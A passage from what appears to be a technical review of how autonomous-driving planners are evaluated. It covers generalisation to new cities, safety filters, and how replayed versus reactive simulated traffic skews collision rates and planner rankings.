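Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston clone further by reinforcement learning on maps of Singapore, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They used no human driving data from the city. The failure rate fell from 58% to 8%, and failures involving a collision fell to 0.7%. The same training on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, so the policy needed training on the local map. In the main test, every vehicle used the same policy, which is easier than driving among people with different habits.

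A test in a familiar city can overstate how well a planner generalises. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 90% of the test scenes in NAVSIM lie within 4 m of a training scene. They split the data by region and compared planners trained on the original and regional splits, using scenes absent from both training sets. Three sensor-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the regional split, while a baseline that uses only the car's own motion scored 1.5 points lower.

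One planner lost 6.9 points at places that the original training drives had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some planners predicted roads outside the cameras' view. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. An earlier study of partly re-rendered scenes found no such drop for a third planner, so the size of the effect may depend on the test. A safety filter that takes the edge of the road from a network that has memorised it can approve a path off the road in a new place.

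Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted an IRL model learned from highD to other countries. They split the model into a shared part and weights for the local driving culture, then recalculated the weights from 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one. In two sample drives, the adapted model's time to collision differed from the human driver's by 0.9 s on average, compared with 3.4 s for a neural network trained on 30% of the local data. However, the two models differ in type as well as in training data.

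The datasets differ in speed as well as culture. German speeds were mostly 15–45 m/s, while the transferred models drove at 0–25 m/s, so congestion may explain much of the contrast. Lu and colleagues measured how closely the car's driving resembled that of local drivers, so a car that leaves too little distance would still score well if local drivers do the same.

Filters may transfer better than learned preferences if they always have a fallback. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applied several run-time filters to unsafe reinforcement learning policies, on the policies' training maps and on an unseen map. Only the filters with a backup manoeuvre prevented all collisions, and they did so on the training and unseen maps. Filters that checked a barrier condition one step at a time allowed some collisions, which fits the earlier point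 that a barrier is valid only if the car can always brake hard enough. The test involved only automated vehicles, so it provides little evidence about human drivers' intentions.

### How log replay distorts the results

Replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle, so driving even slightly slower than the recorded driver can cause a collision. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. If the learned policy drives at 13 m/s, the replayed car hits the ego vehicle after ten seconds. Safety filters add to the problem by slowing the ego vehicle, as the tests of filtered DriveIRL showed.

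Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the effect by running four planners through the same 656 episodes with replayed and with reactive traffic. Their reactive cars follow the recording until something blocks them, then brake. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so driving slightly slower than the human was usually enough to cause one.

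Replay can also hide dangerous driving. If a driver in the recording braked to let the human merge, the replayed car brakes for the learned policy too, even if the policy merges far too late. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139 in reactive traffic. *AETHER* presents this increase as a finding in its abstract, although it was not statistically significant.

Some researchers exclude rear-end collisions, as Geiger and Straehle did for their crash-free highD result and Phan-Minh and colleagues did for DriveIRL. This removes the unfair collisions but also hides those the planner causes by braking without reason. SHAIL's simulator lets the cars behind brake, which is fairer to a cautious planner.

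Simulating reactive traffic requires assumptions about how other drivers behave. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that reactive cars raised the share of scenes without a collision from 92.3% to 98.9%. In a set of dense interactions, however, the ego vehicle's collision rate ranged from 2.1% among the most conservative simulated drivers to 15.6% among the most aggressive. A single collision rate therefore means little unless the researchers also say how the other cars behave. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) similarly argues that defensive driving may work well in countries with cautious drivers and much worse in countries with aggressive ones.

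The choice of traffic model can reverse the ranking of planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested planners in difficult scenes with two kinds of reactive traffic, one controlled by the intelligent driver model and the other by a neural network trained on recorded driving. It scored each planner out of 100.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 68.8 | 85.9 |
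| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 |

In rule-based traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beats the human whose driving was recorded, which suggests that the traffic is unrealistic. PDM-Closed builds its proposals with the intelligent driver model, so it may benefit from cars that follow the same model. Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic fairer, but it could favour planners trained on similar recordings.

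Learned traffic models also suffer from covariate shift. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), they collided much more often when the ego vehicle departed from the recording than when it followed the recording, though still far less often than log replay did when the ego vehicle departed. The models that best reproduced recorded driving were not always the best at reacting. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) got its most robust results by making half of the surrounding cars reactive and replaying the rest.

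When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few cars that followed the intelligent driver model, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5–6% when they repeated a test. One planner's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. Because both the number of cars and their behaviour changed, the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from density.

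### Conditions with little testing

Neither SHAIL nor DRIVE has results for rain or night, and *AETHER* does not model weather. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², a car at DRIVE's speed limit needs 32 m to stop, but DRIVE's distance rule stays at 10 m. Darkness mainly affects perception, which a planner does not handle when it receives exact positions.

Pedestrians are also rare in tests of explicit constraints, and the main example is the toy car of Andrews and colleagues. The results of more realistic tests depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave. In *AETHER*, pedestrians who judge gaps in traffic collided with the ego vehicle in 0.8% of trials, compared with 10–23% for two older pedestrian models. Results also depend on rendering. One planner detected only 69% of the pedestrians inserted into the camera images, so a collision may be caused by the simulator's rendering.

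Few countries are well represented in the data. Las Vegas supplies 74% of NAVSIM's original training scenes, while Singapore, the only city in the dataset with left-hand traffic, supplies 6%. DRIVE's three datasets all come from Germany, so its generalisation test changed the type of road but not the country.
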